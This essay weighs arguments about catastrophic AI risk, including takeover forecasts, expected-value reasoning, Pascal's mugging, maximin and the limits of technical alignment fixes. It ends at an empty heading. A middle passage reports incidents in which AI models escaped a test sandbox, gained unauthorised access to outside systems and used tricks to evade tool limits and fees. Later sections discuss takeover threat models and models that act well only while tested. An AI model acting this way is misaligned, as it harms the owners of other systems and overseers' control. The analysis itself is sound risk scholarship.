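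*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes three steps behind the predictions in *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: AI improves itself in an intelligence explosion, becomes superintelligent and then proves lethally misaligned. El Louadi compared each step with the record of 2023–2025 and found no sustained self-improvement, no "autonomous strategic awareness" and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction. The article concludes that the danger is a speculative hypothesis, inflated by a financial bubble, that distracts people from the concentration of power in technology companies.

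Missing evidence counts against a theory only if the theory implied that the evidence should have appeared by then. Few pessimists expected an intelligence explosion before the end of 2025. Suppose there was a 5% chance of seeing one by then if AI was heading for catastrophe, and a 1% chance if it was not. Its absence would lower a 10% estimate of the probability of catastrophe only to 9.6%. El Louadi's observation is a stronger objection to anyone who expected an explosion by 2025, and a fair reply to people who speak as if one had already happened.

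El Louadi named observations that would count against his view, and some of these are closer to occurring than when he wrote. AI now helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". This is not yet the first link in the chain. The mathematician Klainerman notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

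El Louadi also described current models as "narrow", which is now the weakest part of his case. A system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem may still be unreliable at simpler tasks, but he can no longer support his conclusion by citing AI's limited abilities.

The evidence on misalignment has changed too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

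A fourth case was found in August. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed its own poor security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

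Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement for data, or used link shorteners to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it had reported earlier.

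These incidents resemble the paper clip maximiser on a small scale, because the models treated restrictions as obstacles to finishing a task but showed no hostility to people. The incidents make it harder to dismiss misalignment as science fiction. However, nobody died, and the models were pursuing their assigned tasks rather than long-term plans of their own. In the four most serious cases at Anthropic, the models had also been told that nothing they touched was real.

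The incidents should therefore raise estimates of the risk, but perhaps not by much. We would expect many small failures of this kind whether AI were heading for catastrophe or were an immature technology whose faults engineers would gradually repair. It would be more informative to learn whether such behaviour becomes rarer as models grow more capable, and whether it stays rare in situations that show no sign of being a test.

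### Christiano's warning

Some of the highest recent estimates come from people who have worked on AI safety for years. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than people (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Klainerman also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

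Paul Christiano gave a more detailed warning when he delivered the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped to invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, later led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both he and Hinton spoke at the lectures about the danger of losing control of AI. Christiano began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

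He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth and that nobody could stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that many people would be reasonably likely to die during or soon after a takeover. A takeover is therefore not the same as extinction, so his figures cannot be compared directly with Irving's.

Christiano put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his three-year estimate was close to 50% if AI companies failed to take proactive steps. Together, these estimates imply that the annual risk rises after the first year. If the world has a 90% chance of getting through the first year and a 50% chance of getting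 through all three, the risk must average about 25% a year over the last two.

According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If a takeover requires such AI, and both figures rest on the same assumptions, his estimates imply that the AI would have about a 30% chance of taking over in the same year. A sceptic could doubt that AI will become so powerful so soon, or that it would escape control. Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, but he hopes AI systems will help find a solution.

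His estimates have changed over the years. Longterm Wiki records an earlier post in which he put the overall probability of an AI takeover at 22%. These changes are an indirect sign that he responds to evidence, but the new figure could still be too high, and part of the increase may arise because it is conditional on companies taking no action.

Christiano's forecast is easier to test than most because it has a deadline. But a year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against his view, because he gives such a year a 90% chance. It would raise the odds of the view that a takeover is impossible, relative to his, by only about a ninth. Three years without a takeover would double those odds, unless AI companies had meanwhile taken the steps he asked for, in which case his 50% estimate would no longer apply.

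## How much weight a small chance of catastrophe should carry

Two people can agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about priorities. Suppose Erik and Maya both put it at 1%. Maya wants governments to spend heavily on preventing it, while Erik would rather spend the money on fighting malaria, which is certain to kill people this year. They disagree about how much a small chance of an enormous loss should count, and a better forecast might not reduce that disagreement.

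### Expected value and the size of the future

The standard way to compare such risks is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom applied this method to human extinction. He assumed that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives.

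Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. A safety programme would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million, and a health programme would certainly save 20,000 lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the safety programme would save an expected 8,000 lives, so the health programme is better. If 10¹⁶ future people count too, that figure rises to about 10 billion, and the health programme hardly matters by comparison.

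If officials have overestimated the safety programme's effect a thousandfold, it cuts the risk by only one in a billion. If future people count, the programme is still worth 10 million lives, or 500 times as much as the health programme. The ranking would change only if the estimate were more than 500,000 times too high.

Critics object to this insensitivity to evidence. No experiment could show whether a programme cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million or one in a billion, and on this reasoning the conclusion is the same either way. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers an argument that would make preventing extinction 100 times less valuable, and replies that the value would still be enormous. He uses Bostrom's higher estimate of 10⁵² future lives, which assumes that people will settle space and that most minds will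 run on computers. Even if this estimate has only a 0.01% chance of being right, cutting the risk by one part in 10²⁰ would add 10²⁸ lives in expectation. With stakes this large, hardly any criticism of the probabilities could change the conclusion.

Insensitivity to the exact probability is sometimes reasonable. Homeowners can sensibly buy fire insurance without knowing whether the risk of a fire is 0.2% or 0.4%. Evidence still matters for choosing between two ways of preventing extinction, since a thousandfold error in the estimate of AI risk could mean that the money should go to preventing pandemics instead. But when no realistic error in the probability could change a priority, evidence about that probability no longer affects the priority. This differs from probability neglect because people who reason this way do multiply by the probability, but they multiply it by a number so large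 that the probability makes no difference to the conclusion.

People can also reject Bostrom's assumptions about value. Someone who thinks morality is about helping people, and that nobody is harmed by never being born, would not count the 10¹⁶ future lives as a loss. Bostrom concludes that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he offers this only as a rule of thumb for helping humanity as a whole and accepts that there are other moral ends.

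### Pascal's mugging

If expected value settles every choice, anyone can outweigh a tiny probability by inventing a large enough reward. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with many times that amount. Pascal thinks there may be a one in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000, because he doubts that the man has that much money.

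The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the man has them and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for it. Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one. He finds no flaw in the calculation and hands over his wallet.

Most people agree that Pascal has made a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. One suggestion is that he should ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), mentions several proposed thresholds. The Marquis de Condorcet ignored probabilities of around one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel those of around one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton those below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is just high enough for Pascal to keep his wallet. Any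 such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Condorcet's would mean ignoring the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, which is about one in a million, yet most people think it sensible to wear a seat belt.

Another suggestion is that larger promises are less credible. Pascal reasoned this way about the livres but stopped when the mugger mentioned magic. If a promise of a thousand times more happiness is at least a thousand times less believable, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. Pascal could also have considered opposite possibilities, such as a rival magician who rewards people for keeping their wallets. He has no more reason to believe in one magician than in the other, so the two cancel out.

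These replies work less well when the story is plausible. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's fate. Someone who counts 10⁵² future people might have to buy the stranger the pint.

### Risks of several percent

Many people who worry about AI put the risk at several percent or more, and the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. For this reason, the philosopher Huw Price thinks Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to the debate about AI. The title of his *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) sums up the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for no more than a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on a Space Shuttle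 flight, which carried about seven people, though the agency's engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Roughly one in 10 million commercial flights has a serious accident. Price suggests one in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species.

If the risk is several percent, the case for prevention doesn't depend on counting future generations. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, a programme that cut this to 4.9% would save 8 million people alive today in expectation, 400 times as many as the health programme would. The conclusion can also change with the evidence. If both the risk and the reduction were a thousand times smaller, the AI programme would save 8,000 people in expectation, and the health programme would be the better choice.

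Even a large risk may be hard to reduce. A single donor might lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one in a billion, which brings back the worry about tiny probabilities. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that such work is like voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but few people think voting is a case of Pascal's mugging. It makes more sense to judge the combined effort. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggested that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending had at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that spending would save an expected 80,000 people alive today, at $12,500 each. But the one in 100,000 figure is a guess, and voters know far more about how elections work than donors know about how to prevent an AI catastrophe.

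Price's principle can also help people decide only when a danger deserves serious attention, not which remedy to adopt. A remedy may be useless or have dangers of its own.

### Errors in the argument for a low risk

Some people think that the risk from AI really is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such estimates are hard to trust. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening, they have shown only that this is the chance if their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

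P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk. This makes the overall risk about a thousand times higher than the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they are wrong.

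A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. One physicist put the chance of it causing a black-hole disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the physics is far greater, so the figure overstates how sure anyone can be.

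Someone who calls extinction from AI impossible has the same problem, since they have shown at most that it is impossible if their argument is sound. Very high estimates also have to come down. Suppose a pessimist's argument implies a 99% chance of doom but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were flawed. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 80%. Moderate estimates change much less. Ord and colleagues give the example of a rise from 10% to 10.001%.

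Bostrom's mugger exploits the same idea when he reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible". Under the formula, Pascal need not pay, because finding a flaw in his reasons for doubt would not make magic likely. The importance of a possible flaw depends on how probable the catastrophe would be if the reassuring argument failed. For AI, that probability could be fairly high, since several experts who have studied the subject expect disaster. People defending a low estimate can add a second, independent argument. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

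### Thorstad's result

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will survive for a billion years. But something else might destroy it a century later. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines this possibility using a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the value *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

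*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, but do not affect later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the centuries that may follow, or *v*/*r* in total. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

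Halving this century's risk gains half of *v*, the value of one century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The starting risk cancels out because a higher risk means more danger to remove but less of a future to save. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only *v*.

Pessimism lowers the value of prevention if people can cut the risk only by a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of one point gains half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. The safety programme in the earlier example cut the risk by one in a million, which gains five millionths of a century at a constant risk of 20%. If a century is worth 8 billion lives, the programme is worth 40,000 lives instead of 10 billion. It still beats the health programme, but only by two to one, so a threefold overestimate would reverse the ranking.

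More favorable assumptions do not always make reducing risk much more valuable. Cutting the risk in every future century by 10%, from 20% to 18%, would add only five-ninths of a century's worth of value. If the value of a century grew with the square of its distance from the present, cutting this century's risk by 10% would add 4.5 centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century, but 495 at a risk of 2%.

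The result changes greatly if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, depending on how long the dangerous period lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
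|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

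Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, but future technology will probably be even more powerful. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would happen or why it would make people so much safer. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably overpower a small colony on Mars too.

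However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most for this debate, which is that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Nuclear war remains possible for as long as the weapons exist, whereas the danger from superintelligence may be greatest when people first build it. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this argument and adds that a benevolent superintelligence might also protect humanity from other risks. It gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, the author called it a subjective judgement.

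Even a small chance of lasting safety can account for most of the expected gain. A 5% chance that the most favourable case in the table is correct contributes 8*v* to the expected gain, 80 times the 0.1*v* that Thorstad's basic model gives. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a 1% chance of very high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high.

Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that a claim does not deserve a 1% probability just because someone has thought of it. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most detailed stories about the far future must have tiny probabilities, since no more than one of them can be true. The time of perils also combines several claims: that risk is high now, that it will fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and that it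 will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Chappell answers that reasonable people can differ about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default.

Lasting safety seems much more likely than endless carols, if only because people will try to bring it about. How much more likely is unclear, so people who disagree about the value of prevention may be disagreeing about probabilities after all. Thorstad's result also doesn't affect the argument from present lives, and he allows that some measures may be worth taking purely to benefit people alive today.

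### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has reliable ones for an AI catastrophe. When people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is, they face what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The maximin rule, which is meant for such cases, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Jonas's advice to heed prophecies of doom more than prophecies of bliss is similar in spirit.

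*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either get $100 or get shot. With option B, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, which seems wise if you know nothing about the odds. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in 10 million, you might prefer A.

The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin was reasonable when three conditions all held: people cannot estimate the probabilities, they care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. This rules out Pascal's mugger, but deciding which threats are realistic again requires a rough judgement of probability.

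Bostrom rejects maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome, as a response to existential risk because nothing people do can reduce that risk to zero. Since every option has extinction as its worst outcome, the rule would imply that people "ought all to start partying", as he puts it, because they should choose whatever is best if extinction is about to happen.

Sunstein has both defended and criticised strong precautions. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argued that it makes sense to guard against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, he wrote, and politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, nevertheless called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general,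 because it is likely to reduce well-being. He made exceptions for cases where:

- the worst outcome is very bad and not improbable;
- it is improbable, but so bad that preventing it may still be worth the cost;
- very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones;
- nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two cases, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support prevention, so maximin adds little. It matters most in the last case, but even there Sunstein wants regulators to consider what they would give up. A society that spent heavily on preventing every conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left for hazards with a 90% chance of happening. In his 2024 article, he concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule would not require giving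 up a great deal.

AI often fails the condition about gains, because preventing the worst outcomes could also mean losing what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. How much would be lost depends on the measure. Compulsory safety tests or a six-month pause would delay most of the benefits rather than destroy them, so regulators could justify such steps without knowing the probability of catastrophe. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some measures later prove unnecessary.

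A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to assess. It would give up far more, and as with Jonas's rule, going without a technology could also be fatal. If extinction is possible with or without the ban, maximin gives no basis for choosing between them.

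## Reliance on technical fixes

Critics say that catastrophists rely on engineers to prevent an AI catastrophe, although much of the danger comes from competition between companies and states, reckless or malicious users, and weak institutions. If the critics are right, research could succeed in making AI systems obey their makers and still leave much of the danger in place.

### Weinberg's technological fix

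The phrase "technological fix" comes from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked how far engineers could solve social problems without first changing people's attitudes. Solving a social problem usually means persuading many people to behave differently, whereas an engineering project depends on far fewer decisions. A safer car, for example, protects drunk drivers in a crash even if no one has persuaded them to stay sober.

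Weinberg's boldest example was the hydrogen bomb. He thought it might be the nearest thing to a quick fix for war, because it made a large war too dangerous to start, even though it didn't make anyone more tolerant. But he called the resulting peace fragile and described fixes in general as "incomplete and metastable", since they tend to replace one social problem with another. He thought technology could buy time for social reform but never replace it. Critics who use "technological fix" as an insult are therefore raising an objection that Weinberg had already accepted.

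He also noticed that an attractive solution can draw attention to a problem. He doubted that people would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available as an answer. Engineers may likewise be quicker to notice the dangers of AI that engineering could solve. His own forecasts show how easily a technologist can overrate a favourite remedy. He had little doubt that huge nuclear desalination plants would appear on many dry coasts within twenty years, but such plants are still rare.

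### Alignment and the three rules

In a 2008 article in *Nature*, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to explain why some fixes work and others don't. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they argued that vaccines succeed even in a badly run health system, while a century of research on reading has produced no method that clearly beats the others. They proposed three rules for a successful fix:

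- The technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution.
- People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
- Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists.

Alignment only partly satisfies the rule about cause and effect. A vaccine works even if it is given in a chaotic clinic. An alignment method could be similarly reliable if engineers built it into a system during training and the system then behaved well for every user. But it would make only that system safe, and a company in a hurry could leave it out of another. A single misaligned superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Aligning a system with its user's intentions also does nothing to stop a user who intends harm.

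The rule about clear criteria is harder to meet. Researchers can count how often a chatbot helps with a forbidden request, much as doctors can count cases of measles. But the behaviour of current systems may not predict that of a superintelligence, which could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Even people who fear extinction disagree about how to measure safety. Landau-Taylor reports that some want laws requiring AI models to meet safety benchmarks, while others call this "safetywashing" because it makes current techniques look adequate for dangers they do not address.

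Of the rules for technical fixes, alignment comes closest to meeting the one about a standardised core. AI companies widely use human feedback to train their models, and researchers can keep improving this shared method. But even Christiano, who helped invent it, doubts that it will work for superintelligence.

By these rules, alignment is a reasonable fix for many faults of today's chatbots but a poor one for superintelligence. Sarewitz advises governments to describe research that fails the rules as exploration, which has a significant chance of failure and may succeed only in the long term. Such research can still be worth funding, but anyone who plans to build superintelligence within a few years and align it in time is relying on the research to succeed by a particular date, which is risky.

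The rules are fallible. The blog post *Three rules for technological fixes* records that Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and favoured research on removing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Solar power has since become much cheaper, while carbon removal remains expensive.

### Casper on safety as a permanent task

In 2025 the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued that AI safety is a permanent task for institutions, not a puzzle that researchers can solve once. He thinks that people in AI safety often imagine a single critical moment that will decide humanity's fate, whereas he expects a long series of challenges. His argument has four main steps:

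- If humanity survives the arrival of transformative AI, either a small coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread.
- A lasting monopoly is unlikely, because powerful technologies have consistently spread.
- Once AI spreads, some of its developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.
- Alignment is enough for safety only if the people in control are reliably responsible and no catastrophe arises from the combined effects of many people and systems.

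Casper compares AI with nuclear technology. He argues that engineers have practically solved the "alignment" of nuclear weapons, which detonate when their owners intend them to and almost never otherwise, and that the remaining danger of nuclear war is institutional. He adds that progress on AI alignment could make matters worse by speeding up AI development and making misuse more harmful. He wants safety researchers to prioritize building government capacity, transparency and preparedness for disasters.

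An alignment researcher commented on the essay that hardly anyone in the field thinks technical success would be sufficient. The researcher wrote that Yudkowsky and Christiano reject the idea, and that most people who work on alignment regularly discuss governance and the danger of a race between developers. Casper answered that he was judging people by their actions, and that large parts of the community act as if alignment were enough. The researcher considered this circular, because someone who counts only technical researchers as the AI safety community will find that its members do technical research. The researcher added that many others who share their fears work on policy.

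The researcher's reply convincingly defends what people in the field believe, but it is less convincing about how they divide their effort, because researchers can acknowledge a problem while too few of them work on it. Neither side offered a count that would settle the matter.

Casper and the researcher also disagreed about whether better alignment methods are necessary. Casper thought existing methods were more likely than not already good enough. The researcher expected future AI to be much harder to align, and thought safety would require both adequate methods and people who used them. The strictest containment for dangerous viruses, for example, was worth inventing even though some laboratories still work without it.

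The incidents of 2026 partly support each of them, since Anthropic's poor security was an institutional failure and its models' harmful actions were an alignment failure. Casper's claim that existing methods are probably good enough now looks doubtful, but this does not undermine his main point that good methods would not be sufficient.

Another commenter argued that an aligned superintelligence could help people overcome the coordination failures that worry Casper, so the institutional task might last decades rather than forever. Casper replied that people could easily use this view to justify harmful actions. A company that expected the first aligned superintelligence to settle everything would have a strong reason to race to build it.

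### Nielsen's doubt about alignment as a goal

The physicist Michael Nielsen, also writing in 2025, thinks that superintelligence would be dangerous even if it never escaped human control, because of the power it would give to anyone who used it. He draws on Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which holds that there may be a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of destroying civilisation. Nobody knows of such a "recipe for ruin", as Nielsen calls it, but a superintelligence might find one much sooner than people would.

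If a member of a doomsday cult asked an AI system for an exceptionally deadly virus, a well-aligned system would refuse, but the cult could look for a system without safeguards. Nielsen cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that removing the safeguards of an openly available model cost only a few hundred dollars. Some groups have intended to cause mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, recruited people with scientific training and made the nerve gas sarin.

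Nielsen concludes that much alignment research is counterproductive because it makes AI more useful to customers, and so helps companies develop dangerous capabilities faster, but does not stop others from building unsafe systems. He argues that companies will pay for the kinds of safety their customers want, while society neglects the kinds no one can sell. The history of training with human feedback supports part of this argument. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, observe that such training was arguably crucial in making AI reliable enough to succeed commercially.

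However, alignment may still be the right goal. Keeping a superintelligence away from terrorists will not save people if they cannot control it themselves. If they can, they could use it to detect pathogens and develop defences, or instruct it not to pursue technologies that society cannot manage. Nielsen acknowledges that alignment work reduces some risks. His argument is strongest against research that mainly makes products more attractive, and weaker against research that would reveal whether a system was safe to build.

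### The doomed rock climber

Nielsen objects to the side effects of alignment research. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could do harm even if they worked as intended, because they might postpone a failure until AI was more powerful. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a likely death.

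The argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur. A failure here means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome for the world.
- Safety measures increase the power that AI is expected to have when it first fails.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

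The three philosophers doubt that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches. They also think that near-perfect safety requires precision that becomes ever harder to achieve, whereas causing damage does not. Even if safety and danger stayed in balance on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough.

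The weakest premise is that failure is certain. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one 10 million. Let *h* be the chance that the early failure would lead people to halt development, and *s* the chance that safety work would prevent the later failure. Assume that safety work always prevents the early failure, and that the later one happens unless a halt or safety work stops it. The expected number of deaths is then

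without safety work: 10,000 + (1 − *h*) × 10 million;

with safety work: (1 − *s*) × 10 million.

Safety work saves lives on balance if *s*, its chance of preventing the disaster, is greater than *h* − 0.001, where *h* is the chance that an accident would halt development. Cappelen and colleagues assume that failure is certain, which in effect sets *s* to zero. Safety work then does harm if an accident has more than a 0.1% chance of halting development. If safety work has a 30% chance of success, it does harm only if an accident has more than a 30.1% chance of halting development.

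The premise about power is also weak, because it depends on a smaller first failure leading to a better future overall. A climber with a broken ankle stops climbing, but AI companies might carry on after an accident. Cappelen and colleagues raise this problem themselves with the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but saving it is still right if the town and city cannot be saved. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters will happen regardless, and they concede that the overall effect of safety measures in such cases is complicated.

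Cappelen and Hawthorne later developed the idea with Simon Goldstein. As Sterri and Skjelbred describe it, the three suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban on research into dangerous AI. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to allow serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. The strategy also requires an accident bad enough to alarm the public but not so bad that it is too late to act. A deceptive system might give no warning, and companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch they had fixed. The incidents of 2026 did not lead to a ban, although they are a poor test because nobody died.

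### Building AI first to make it safe

The most consequential technical fix is to build powerful AI before less careful people do. It resembles Weinberg's example of the hydrogen bomb, because responsible people try to reduce a danger by possessing the dangerous technology. Weinberg wrote that a fix takes human shortcomings as given and either works around them or uses them. People who want to be the first to build powerful AI treat the race between developers as unchangeable and try to win it.

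Landau-Taylor argues that warnings about AI helped create the companies that now frighten the people who issued those warnings. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. OpenAI began as a non-profit with the stated aim of developing AI for humanity's benefit rather than for financial return. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment.

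Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether publicity might encourage people to build the technology. He writes that both thought this was entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risk. He concludes that the doomers have brought about what they feared.

His history makes it likely that fear of AI influenced who founded these companies, but it does not show how much later powerful AI would have arrived without them. Google and others were already investing heavily in AI, and in 2017 Google researchers published the design behind most modern chatbots. The companies that catastrophists helped found may have sped up AI by several years or only a few months.

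Whether a careful company should try to build superintelligence first depends on how much the added competition increases the risk. Suppose a careless company has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and a careful one has a 30% chance. If the careful company stays out, the careless one will win, so the overall risk is 50%. If the careful company joins and has a 40% chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50%, or 42%. But if the competition makes both companies hurry, raising each one's risk by 10 percentage points, the overall risk is 52%, higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

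### Anthropic and the statement of November 2026

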